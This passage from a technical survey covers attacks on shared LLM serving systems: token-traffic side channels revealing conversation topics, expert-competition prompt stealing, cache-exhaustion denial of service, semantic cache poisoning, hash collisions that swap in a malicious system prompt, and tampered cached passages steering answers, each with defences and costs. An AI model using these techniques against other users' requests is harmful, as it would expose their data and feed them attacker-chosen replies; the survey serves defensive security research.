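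On the same vLLM server, a classifier that used only arrival times reached 14.4%. When Wei and colleagues simulated a heavily loaded server, this fell to 6.4%, while packet sizes were unaffected.

These tests all involve recognising a known question. When patients rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to about 19% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. In another test, the observer did not know the questions at all and trained on a list of 50 common diseases. The observer named a disease with similar symptoms in 23 to 36% of cases, compared with 6% when picking at random from the list.

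REST also exposes the store of text from which it copies its drafts, because a run of tokens that arrives together must have been in that store. An ordinary user can collect such runs by watching their own replies. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 public chatbot conversations. They warn that a company might fill such a store with proprietary documents or its users' conversations, and advise using only public or anonymised text.

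### Separating the two signals

A packet's size depends on both the number of tokens in it and the number of characters in those tokens, so results based on packet size do not show how much of the leaked information comes from speculation. Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length to test this. Accuracy stayed above 50%, so token counts alone carry much of the information.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the two signals separately on several kinds of service. (This is not the group behind *HIJACKKV*.) In the medical test, the observer chose among ten topics, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

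| Service | Tokens per step only | Character lengths included |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 73.3% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek's API | 72.6% | 93.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 11.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o's API | 11.0% | 73.0% |
| Chatbot built on vLLM, with speculative decoding | 77.7% | 91.6% |
| vLLM's API, with speculative decoding | 76.5% | 87.4% |

DeepSeek's models predict several tokens at a time, a form of speculation, and an observer could identify the topic from the token counts alone in almost three quarters of cases. For GPT-4o, everything the observer learned came from the lengths of the streamed text, not the token counts. Zhang and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier findings for OpenAI's models and suspect that OpenAI had changed how it packs tokens. The APIs leaked less than the chatbots because they put several tokens in each packet, so an observer sees only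 their combined length.

NetEcho tries to recover both sides of a conversation, not just its topic. The attacker uses the same application as the victim, records many conversations with their traffic, and finds those whose traffic most resembles the victim's. A language model then writes text that fits both these examples and the observed lengths. The paper reports recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. Recovery was easier because the prompts were structured questionnaires and contract clauses on a limited range of topics, and the attacker had collected thousands of similar ones. As in Weiss and colleagues' work, a recovered text counted as a success if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original. The result applies best to specialised applications whose users ask similar questions.

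### Finding one conversation among thousands

A government or internet provider that monitors many users has a harder task than choosing among ten topics, because most traffic is unrelated to what it is looking for. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft studied this case with 28 commercial models, using the question of whether money laundering is legal as the target. They sent 100 versions of the question 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and tested the classifiers on versions they had not used for training.

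The attack's score is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are targets, and recall is the share of target conversations that the observer flags. A perfect attack scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% here. The attack scored above 97% on seventeen of the models. Sizes accounted for most of this performance on services that sent one token at a time. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with times alone. On Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens together, times were at least as informative as sizes. The experiment does not show how much of either signal comes from speculative decoding.

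McDonald and Bar Or then estimated the precision if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5 to 20% recall, and for eight of these, 100% precision at 50% recall.

The projections rest on little data. A precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, and the paper's own figures suggest that the test included only about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. For several models, precision drops from 100% straight to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. A single false alarm in 2,340 explains this drop, since it corresponds to about 4.3 in 10,000:

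0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10.5%

A single false alarm in the test is therefore the difference between an apparently perfect attack and one in which nine out of ten alarms are false. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 1.5% of the alarms raised by an observer with 20% recall would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading their results conservatively. But their classifiers improved with more training data, and they note that an observer could watch the same user over many conversations, so a determined observer might do better than their test suggests.

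*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) provides a common dataset of 60,000 interactions for such attacks. An observer could identify with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had written a reply, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as summarising or coding. The dataset also covers groups of AI agents that work on a task together. An observer of the traffic between these agents and their model could identify with up to 90.7% accuracy which of ten kinds of task they were working on.

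Despite the paper's title, Pouryousef and colleagues ran all of these models on their own hardware, and the observer always knew the complete list of possible answers. The dataset makes attacks easier to compare, but it provides little evidence of how exposed today's commercial services are or how well an observer could find a rare topic.

### What the defences cost

The two groups that measured padding and grouping used different attacks and scores. Wei and colleagues report how often the observer picked the right question out of 50, and McDonald and Bar Or report the area under the precision–recall curve.

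| Defence | Tested on | Score without | Score with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding to a fixed size | REST, LADE and BiLD (Wei and colleagues) | Up to 100% | 2% (guessing) | 230 times as many bytes of text |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | REST (Wei and colleagues) | 100% | 27% | 5 to 8 times as many bytes of text |
| Grouping tokens from 20 steps | REST (Wei and colleagues) | 100% | 52% | Text appears later, in larger pieces |
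| Grouping tokens from 20 steps | LADE (Wei and colleagues) | 65% | 9.2% | As above |
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure (McDonald and Bar Or) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Not reported |
| Grouping five tokens | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI (McDonald and Bar Or) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears later, in larger pieces |
| Adding dummy packets | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI (McDonald and Bar Or) | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |

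The factor of 230 overstates how much traffic fixed padding would add, because it compares 1,024 bytes with only the four or five bytes of text in a typical packet. Carlini and Nasr found that Claude's server also wrapped each token in about 150 bytes of formatting. With that formatting included, packets would grow roughly eightfold. Fixed padding does not change when packets arrive.

McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for their summary because it was unusually resistant to the defences. For most of the other models they tested, grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk. They also think random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, even though a score of 92.9% still seems high. This is plausible, because a few more false alarms can sharply reduce precision when the topic is rare. But some services that already grouped tokens remained exposed.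 Gemini 2.5 Pro sent nearly 18 tokens at a time, and the projected precision was still 100% at 5% recall, though it fell to 4% at 10% recall.

A server can hide the timing by sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr estimate that an interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but 50 to 300% more traffic. At 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic would be under 10% and each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later. If all messages also have the same size, the observer learns nothing from individual tokens, but can still tell how long the reply was from when the stream ends. *Time Will Tell* (2024) inferred private attributes of a request from the total response time, which grows with the number of output tokens. In one test over the internet, this worked on GPT-4o 74.7% of the time.

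Random delays add less overhead than a fixed rate but protect less. They would obscure the gaps between packets, much as the simulated server load did in Wei and colleagues' test, but would leave packet sizes unchanged. Turning speculation off removes the variation in tokens per step, but the provider loses the speedup, which Liu and colleagues found to be much smaller in large batches. Turning it off also does not hide character lengths, which were enough to identify 92% of topics in the chatbot built on GPT-4o.

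### Which services have protection

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models on Azure. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text to streamed responses, as Cloudflare had done the year before. Some providers declined to act and others never answered. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably for efficiency rather than privacy. The published Whisper Leak results all predate these fixes.

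A provider's padding protects only the connection between the provider and its customer. The shop's support assistant receives padded messages from the provider, removes the padding, and may then send the text to the shopper's browser one token at a time. Someone on the shopper's Wi-Fi sees the unpadded stream. The vLLM chatbot in Zhang and colleagues' test was set up this way, with padding on the model server, and the observer still identified 91.6% of topics. Of the seven common deployment types they examined, only the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves were fully protected. The shop would have to add its own padding, which popular chatbot-building tools such as Next.js and FastChat did not support when Zhang and colleagues examined them.

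## What can requests in the same batch do to one another?

One forward pass of the model processes tokens from many customers at once, but requests in the same batch normally exchange no content. The engine stacks the tokens as rows of a matrix and multiplies it by the model's weights, so each row of the result depends only on the same row of the input. Attention combines tokens, but the engine compares each token only with earlier tokens of the same request.

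Requests in the same batch share the GPU's time and memory, and in some models they also compete for limited capacity inside the model. One request could therefore affect another's confidentiality, output or availability, meaning how soon the reply arrives.

### Competition for experts

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits part of each layer into separate networks, called experts, and a small component called a gate selects the experts that process each token. Because each token uses only some of the experts, very large models take less computation to run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

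In the most common scheme, the gate sends each token to the experts with the highest scores for that token. Other customers' tokens make no difference unless an expert can accept only a limited number of tokens per pass. In the basic version of this limit, experts accept tokens in the order they appear in the batch. When an expert is full, the model either sends later tokens to another expert or drops them, so that they continue to the next layer without that expert's contribution. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) shows in a toy experiment that an attacker whose tokens come first can fill an expert and so change the reply to a request later in the batch. Mixtral, an open MoE model, has no such limit as released and is not vulnerable to this attack.

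Expert choice reverses the selection, so that each expert picks the tokens with the highest scores from the whole batch. The number it picks is

K = B · L · γ / N

where B is the number of requests, L their length in tokens, N the number of experts and γ the average number of experts per token. With four requests of ten tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert picks five of the 40 tokens. Whether it picks a particular token depends on the scores of the other 39, most of which belong to other requests.

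*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use this competition to learn a neighbour's text. If the attacker correctly guesses the victim's next token, the guess and the real token get exactly the same score. When an expert has room for only one of them, the software studied breaks the tie by position in the batch. Changing the order of the two requests therefore changes the attacker's own output only if the guess was right. An attacker can check a complete guessed prompt with two queries (membership inference), or recover a prompt by repeating the test token by token (reconstruction).

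The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages in full, with about 100 queries to the target model per token. But each message was a single common English word, spelled out letter by letter, and the attacker chose among only 27 characters. The target was the first two layers of Mixtral, which the researchers had switched to expert-choice routing. They also rounded some internal values to make ties more likely.

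The attacker must have a copy of the model, control where requests sit in the batch, and have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside the attacker's own requests. On a service with continuous batching, a victim normally sends a message once, and the scheduler decides which requests run with it. The attacker must also work out which experts processed each token. With D layers of N experts, there are up to 2^(D·N) possibilities. Two layers of eight experts give up to 65,536, and Mixtral's 32 layers, also with eight experts per layer, would give up to 2^256. Yona and colleagues call the attack currently infeasible against real systems, but they expect that better methods could remove much of this search and perhaps the need for a copy of the model.

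No model known to be in commercial use in 2026 meets these premises. DeepSeek-V4 selects experts using a fixed hash of the token's identity in the first several layers and scores computed for that token in the rest. Neither rule compares one customer's tokens with another's. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* also lists several MoE models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b, that gave the same output regardless of the batch when run in a mode that removes rounding differences. Their outputs should have changed with the batch if one request's tokens could displace another's. The evidence is weaker for closed models, because their developers rarely publish how they assign tokens to experts.

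A provider that did use expert choice could prevent the leak by making each expert choose from each customer's tokens separately. Yona and colleagues also suggest randomising the batch order or the experts' capacity, since the attack depends on controlling both precisely.

The choice of experts can also expose text without any competition between requests. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* describes a decoder that recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages using only the experts selected for each token. Ordinary customers cannot see these choices, but operators who record them for performance monitoring should protect the records as carefully as the prompts.

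### Why an identical prompt can get a different reply

Other requests in the batch can also change a reply by accident, in both dense and MoE models. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often gets different replies. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, and the rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added.

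Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again leaves 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

The order in which an LLM adds numbers depends on how many requests are running. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explained that kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, give the same result every time for exactly the same batch. With a large batch, a kernel can give each GPU core complete sums. With a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add up the partial results. Customers cannot see or control how busy the server is, so to them the reply varies at random.

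Besides batch size, another cause is how the engine divides a request's work between prefill and decode. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that this division, which the scheduler and the prefix cache both influence, changes how the engine groups the request's keys. A cache hit can therefore slightly change the numbers behind a reply, even though the reused keys and values belong to the same text.

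Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open MoE model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranked higher, and every later token depended on that choice. With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical.

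Most such differences are harmless changes in wording, but some change the answer. Xin and colleagues found that varying only the load on an SGLang server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports larger effects in reasoning models, where an early difference can alter the rest of a long chain of reasoning. An operator who replays a logged request to investigate a complaint may therefore get a different reply from the one the customer saw.

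The same effect could make a model refuse a harmful request on a quiet server and answer it on a busy one. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall change in safety when the other requests in the batch changed, though the test could detect only overall changes of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Individual results rarely changed, but when they did, they more often became unsafe than safe. These changes disappeared with batch-invariant kernels. Batching therefore seems to have little influence on refusals, though a provider that handles millions of harmful requests would still see some of these changes.

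These rounding differences don't let one customer read another's request. They depend on how the engine arranges the batch, not on what the other requests contain, so the most a customer could infer from varying replies is how busy the server is.

### The price of identical replies

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. The simplest way to ensure this is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, which rules out kernels that are faster at particular sizes. For attention over long texts, Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of each piece of the sum instead of the number of pieces. A text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

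LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted these kernels within weeks. The measured costs vary widely:

| Measured by | Method | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 1,000 short replies from an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS, 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 256 requests to an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU | 34% more time on average |
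| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, each on four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal latency per output token |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Detent | As above | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal latency per output token |

The built-in modes look much worse in the later tests partly because those tests used larger models spread over several GPUs, which must also add up one another's results in a fixed order. Xin and colleagues built a system called Detent that avoids most of the slowdown. They found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises because the engine selects a different kernel or setting for each batch. Detent fixes only the few values that let the batch influence this selection. An operator has to tune these values for the expected traffic, and values tuned for a different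 kind of workload can make replies take up to 4.17 times as long.

*CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a fixed shape. The engine then always chooses the same kernels, so most of them only have to give a request the same result regardless of its position in the batch.

A request that needs a reproducible reply can slow down other customers' requests in the same batch. If an engine runs the whole batch with the same kernels, that one request forces all the others onto the slower, deterministic ones. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one such request cut the batch's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators have mostly limited deterministic inference to debugging and verification. LMSYS also recommended limiting SGLang's deterministic mode to those uses.

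Support for batch invariance has spread since 2025. vLLM offers it as a beta feature that operators must switch on, and warns that it may reduce performance. The feature works on recent NVIDIA and AMD data-centre GPUs and some Intel ones. SGLang's mode handled only dense models at first, but Xin and colleagues also ran it on an MoE model. DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for DeepSeek-V4 so that training and inference produce bit-for-bit identical numbers. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own replies and small mismatches can make training fail.

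### How one customer can delay another

Requests on a shared engine constantly affect one another's speed. A long prefill holds up every reply in the same step, and a cache hit speeds up the requests queued behind it, as Sun and Xiao showed. In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker deliberately causes delays, trying to make the service unusable for others.

Earlier attacks of this kind tried to make a model write for as long as possible. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan et al., 2026) tested one on vLLM and found that it barely affected other users. Even when 50 to 75% of requests were hostile, normal users' TTFT rose by only 3 to 5.7%. With continuous batching, a very long reply occupies one place in the batch while ordinary requests keep passing through the others. Wang and colleagues estimate that when memory is plentiful, a hostile request adds a delay of at most its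 own prefill time divided by the number of places. With a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, that is about 6 milliseconds. Time per output token rose by about 7%, because all requests in the batch read their cached keys and values through the same memory connection.

This protection fails when the KV cache fills the GPU's memory. Suppose 20 blocks of 16 tokens are free and the first request in the queue has a 1,000-token prompt, which needs 63 blocks. The next request needs only seven, but it must also wait because vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the replies already in progress grow until they run out of blocks, the scheduler interrupts the most recently admitted request, and the engine must later recompute that request's keys and values. A shortage of one block can therefore force the engine to reprocess thousands of tokens.

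Wang and colleagues built an attack that keeps an engine in this state. The table shows the average effect on normal users when the attacker's requests looked like ordinary text.

| Model | TTFT, normal | TTFT, under attack | Time per output token, normal | Time per output token, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 35 ms | 194 ms |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 68 ms | 244 ms |
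| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 38 ms | 90 ms |

The paper highlights a range of 75 to 742 times the normal TTFT, which covers only the first two models. For the third, TTFT rose by a factor of 68. The slowest 1% of Qwen3 users waited more than six minutes for a first token. At the prices the researchers assumed, each of these attacks cost less than a dollar. Services with short prompts are not safer. For two of the three models, TTFT rose by a larger factor with short instructions than with long conversations, although replies in progress slowed down more with long conversations.

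The same experiments weaken the claim that older attacks are harmless. The older ExtendAttack raised TTFT to 10.55 seconds on Gemma and 13.29 seconds on the DeepSeek model, where it did more damage than the new attack with ordinary-looking text. In both cases the scheduler had interrupted hundreds or thousands of requests, which means memory had run out. Whether an attack affects other users seems to depend mainly on whether it fills the memory, which the new attack does more reliably and usually at lower cost.

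Wang and colleagues ran their tests on a server with eight L40S GPUs and did not attack any live service. More memory makes the attack less effective. When they spread one copy of the model over four GPUs instead of two, delays fell sharply, and with eight GPUs an attack of the same strength no longer worked. Heavy normal traffic makes the attack easier because it already fills part of the memory. In a replay of real traffic, it lowered the attack's cost by 40%. A large provider would also spread customers over many copies of the model, so exhausting one copy's memory would affect only the users whose requests the router sent to that copy.

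#### Scheduler defences

An attacker with several accounts can get around limits on the number of requests per account. Wang and colleagues recommend limiting how much cache memory each customer can hold across all of their accounts. This is harder when customers connect through a relay, because the provider may see them all as one customer. A quota on the relay would protect the provider's other customers, but one hostile customer could still use up the quota shared by everyone behind the relay, unless the relay set its own limits.

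A firm cap on reply length also makes it harder to fill the memory. The scheduler can let small requests pass a large one that does not fit, or use fair queuing, which divides capacity evenly between customers. Either change removes most of the waiting at the front of the queue. However, fair queuing can starve legitimate customers who work with long documents if it is applied too strictly. Neither change helps replies in progress, because running requests still hold their memory. Filters that look for strange text would miss the attack, since its prompts can be ordinary sentences.

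Sending streamed tokens in groups, which some providers already do, also makes the attack less efficient. The attacker can no longer measure the time between individual tokens, which reflects how full the shared memory is. Wang and colleagues leave a larger test of attacks and defences to future work, so providers have little evidence yet on how well these measures work together.

MoE models add another bottleneck because operators often place different experts on different GPUs. *RepetitionCurse* (2025) reports that some unusual prompts send all their tokens to the same few experts, overloading those experts' GPUs while other GPUs wait. Inference systems typically set no explicit limit on this imbalance. A strict cap on tokens per expert would limit the delay, but if customers shared the cap, their requests would again compete for experts. That competition let the attacker in Hayes and colleagues'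 work change the reply to another request in the batch.

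## Can a shared cache give a user the wrong content?

A shared cache can give a user the wrong content, as well as reveal that someone sent a text. If the server retrieves an entry that does not match the request, the user may receive another person's data, the answer to a different question, or a reply that an attacker prepared. Some of these faults require an attacker, while others occur in normal operation.

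A server finds cached entries by a key, which it computes from the request. Reuse is correct only if two requests with the same key would have produced the same result and the second user is allowed to use the first user's entry. For a model's stored attention keys and values, the cache key must reflect the tokens, the text before them, the model and its version, and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task or customer). For an image, the cache key must reflect the dimensions and colour information as well as the pixels. The cache key must also include the owner or trust domain, which Addagada points out is missing when engines compute keys from tokens alone.

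Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*, a paper from the February 2026 NDSS security conference, write the calculation as

key = H(S(data, metadata), namespace)

where S turns the input into a sequence of bytes, H is a hash function and the namespace identifies the owner. The key is sound only if S never gives different inputs the same bytes, H practically never gives different bytes the same hash, and different owners always get different keys.

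The consequences of a fault depend on what the cache stores. Application caches hold finished content, such as account records or complete replies, so a fault can directly show one user another user's text. Model caches hold intermediate numbers, and a fault there usually changes how the model processes the user's own prompt.

### Another user's chat titles

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw titles from other people's chat histories. In its report, OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to read user information from an application cache. Requests to the cache and the answers to them travelled in order through a shared connection. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data had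 the expected type, the server accepted it even when it belonged to someone else.

A change to OpenAI's servers that morning had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. The fault may have exposed the names, email addresses, last four digits of card numbers and other payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. It did not expose full card numbers.

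The server looked up the right entry but delivered it to the wrong request, so a better cache key would not have prevented the error. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. Any cache of personal content can use the same check if it stores the owner with each entry.

### Similar questions with different answers

Semantic caches also hold finished replies, but they accept approximate matches on purpose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, explain why this conflicts with security. With a cryptographic hash function, changing one word of a text changes its whole key unpredictably, so it is impractical to construct a second text with the same key. But a semantic cache saves work only if a small change in wording leaves the key almost the same.

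They also derive a lower limit on the share of wrong hits for a stored reply:

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − c / h

If h is the share of incoming questions that match a cached entry, and c is the share that its reply would answer correctly, then at least 1 − c/h of the hits are wrong. For example, if 25% of questions match the entry but its reply correctly answers 10% of questions, at least 1 − 0.10 / 0.25 = 60% of the hits are wrong. Loosening the similarity threshold raises h without changing c, so this minimum rises.

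Wrong hits are common even without an attacker. Questions about returning shoes with and without a receipt have similar embeddings but may need different answers. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed three sets of prompts through a semantic cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90. On 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, 84.2% of hits were invalid, compared with 85.8% for search queries and 46.7% for classification tasks. A hit counted as valid only if the benchmark classed the two prompts as equivalent, so some hits counted as invalid may have returned usable replies.

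An attacker can exploit the same weakness by submitting a question that resembles what other users are likely to ask but leads the model to give a harmful answer. The cache stores that answer and returns it to users who later ask something similar. This attack, called cache poisoning, requires only an ordinary account that shares the cache. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) reports success rates of 88% on GPTCache (the largest open-source semantic cache), 82% on Amazon's cloud, 89% on Microsoft's and 87% on Alibaba's. The researchers did not know which embedding models the three clouds used.

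Businesses add these cloud caches to their own products, so a poisoned entry mainly endangers other users of the same product. The entry must still be in the cache when someone asks a matching question. Alibaba's entries expire after 10 seconds by default, and on a busy service new entries quickly push out old ones. An attacker can renew the entry, but the attack may still work only intermittently.

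The damage can be greater if the cache stores an AI agent's planned actions. In a test of such agents, Zhang, Liu and colleagues' method produced a false match 90.6% of the time. These false matches led the agents to use the wrong tools and sharply reduced the accuracy of their answers.

#### Checking a match before using it

Dividing the cache between trust domains stops an attacker in one domain from poisoning replies in another. It does not protect users from attackers in their own domain or prevent accidental mismatches. A stricter similarity threshold reduces both problems but also rejects useful matches.

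Another option is to have a language model review each match. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu and colleagues simulated a customer service system with GPTCache's default settings, and the cache answered 66% of customers' requests with poisoned entries on average and 72% at most. (The paper's introduction gives 75%, which its detailed results do not support.) When a small model reviewed each match, the average fell to 27%. The review adds between 0.2 and 3 seconds before the first token, which offsets part of the time the cache saves. GPTCache's maintainers accepted the review as an optional feature.

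The defence in *Similarity Is Not Validity* is much faster. It relies on the observation that a poisoned question consists of a version of the target question plus extra text that steers the answer. Removing the extra text should therefore make the stored question more similar to the new user's question. The system computes

gain = max over s of sim(s, q) − sim(k, q)

where q is the new question, k is the stored one, s is a shortened version of k, and sim is the similarity of their embeddings. If the full stored question has a similarity of 0.91 and a shortened version has 0.97, the gain is 0.06. Cutting an honest paraphrase usually lowers the similarity. Since removing a harmless instruction such as "please answer briefly" can also produce a gain, a second test checks whether the removed text influenced the stored answer. The system rejects the match only if both tests raise suspicion.

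At a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of valid matches, this defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries, depending on the type of attack. It adds about 0.02 to 0.12 milliseconds per match, because the system computes the embeddings of the shortened versions in advance. A language model acting as a judge took 4.4 seconds. Attackers who adapted to the defence did worse, but the strongest still succeeded 8.7% of the time.

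The defence is much less effective against ordinary mismatches. On the LMArena prompts, it removed 30.6% of all hits, and most of those removed were invalid. Based on the paper's figures, about 78% of the remaining hits would be invalid, compared with 84% before. An operator whose customers ask varied questions would therefore still serve many wrong answers after blocking most attacks.

### Two inputs with the same key

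A prefix cache requires an exact match, but engines such as vLLM compare hashes instead of tokens. If two texts have the same hash, which is called a collision, the engine can use one text's keys and values for the other. Accidental collisions are rare, but an attacker can construct one if the hash function was designed for speed rather than security.

*Cache Me, Catch You* identifies such functions in the prefix caches of five model-serving systems (vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and TGI). SGLang avoided this fault because it finds matching prefixes in a tree of tokens. In tests on vLLM 0.6.4, the researchers found a collision in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, for roughly $0.05. A malicious system prompt then replaced a genuine one, and later replies followed the malicious prompt.

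The attacker must know the genuine text and store the colliding entry while the genuine one is not in the cache. This is difficult for a popular system prompt, because frequent requests keep it in the cache. It is easier if the attacker supplies both texts. In another test, a model reviewing code for security problems missed a malicious software package. The lines that loaded the package had the same key as an earlier, harmless part of the code, so the model used the stored values for the harmless part and never processed the malicious lines.

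Images had a simpler problem, which was that vLLM computed an image's key from its pixel bytes but left out its dimensions. The same 600 pixels can form a picture 20 pixels wide and 30 high or one 30 wide and 20 high. The two pictures look different but had the same key. The researchers built a moderation system meant to reject photos of dogs. After it had approved a distorted picture, it also approved a clear photo of a dog with the same pixel bytes. Some images that differed only in their colour tables also shared a key.

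Each fault has a direct repair:

| Fault | Repair | Adopted by |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can calculate prefix collisions in advance | Add a secret random value to the hash | vLLM, as an option, and AIBrix |
| The hash function is too weak | Use SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function | vLLM's newer engine, as an option |
| The key omits an image's dimensions or colours | Convert images to a standard format and include their structure in the key | vLLM and TensorRT-LLM |

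With a secret random value, an attacker has to search for collisions by sending requests to the service. Wu and colleagues estimate that this would take about 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) messages and cost $88 million. With SHA-256, finding any collision would take about 2¹²⁸ calculations. SHA-256 takes ten times as long to compute as the old hash but adds only 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds for a 1,000-token prompt.

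The maintainers of SGLang, rtp-llm and LMDeploy also confirmed the faults reported to them. The researchers could not assess closed services such as OpenAI's and Google's, whose hash functions and image-encoding methods are not public.

### Passages that carry traces of earlier text

Even a perfect hash of a passage is not enough if the system reuses the passage's cached keys and values in a new context. Each layer of a model mixes information from earlier tokens into the representation of the current one, and the next layer computes its keys and values from that mixture. The cached keys and values therefore contain information from the text that originally came before the passage.

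Exact prefix reuse requires that earlier text to match too, so another user cannot alter the stored values by sending ordinary requests. Position-independent reuse drops this requirement and takes values computed in a different context. *CacheBlend* (Yao, Li and colleagues) notes that these values do not reflect how the passage relates to the text that now comes before it.

Systems such as CacheBlend recompute some reused values to limit the loss of accuracy. In *HIJACKKV*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Zhang and colleagues measured this loss with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy on one set of questions was 73% without reuse, 58% with reuse and no recomputation, and 68% when CacheBlend recomputed a tenth of the reused values.

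The same mismatch lets an attacker influence other users' replies. The attacker has the service process a harmless shared document after text designed to alter the document's keys and values. When another user's prompt contains the document, the system reuses those keys and values, and the model may give the answer the attacker chose. The attacker's text never appears in the user's prompt, so a filter that checks the prompt can't detect it.

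HIJACKKV changed the model's answer in an average of 94% of cases across three models and four question sets, and it produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in about 90%. In a control test, putting random text in front of the document never produced the chosen answer.

The attacker in these tests had an identical copy of the model. When the researchers prepared the attack on an eight-billion-parameter model and used it against a 70-billion-parameter model, the answer still changed about 75% of the time, but it matched the attacker's chosen answer only 37% of the time. An attacker without a copy of the model could therefore make a service's answers unreliable more easily than control them.

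#### Which services meet the conditions

This can happen only if the service reuses cached passages outside their original context and shares them between users. The prompt caching that OpenAI and Anthropic document requires a matching prefix, so it does not meet the first condition. LMCache, a caching layer that works with engines such as vLLM, offers a commercial version of CacheBlend's technique. A company that uses such a system to let all its staff query the same documents could meet both conditions.

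The attacker's version of the document must also enter the cache and stay there until someone else uses it. Popular documents usually have a cached version already, and obscure ones seldom appear in another user's prompt, so Zhang and colleagues consider the attack most practical for moderately shared material, such as internal documents, code files and instructions for AI agents. They tested it on their own machines with public datasets, not on a live service.

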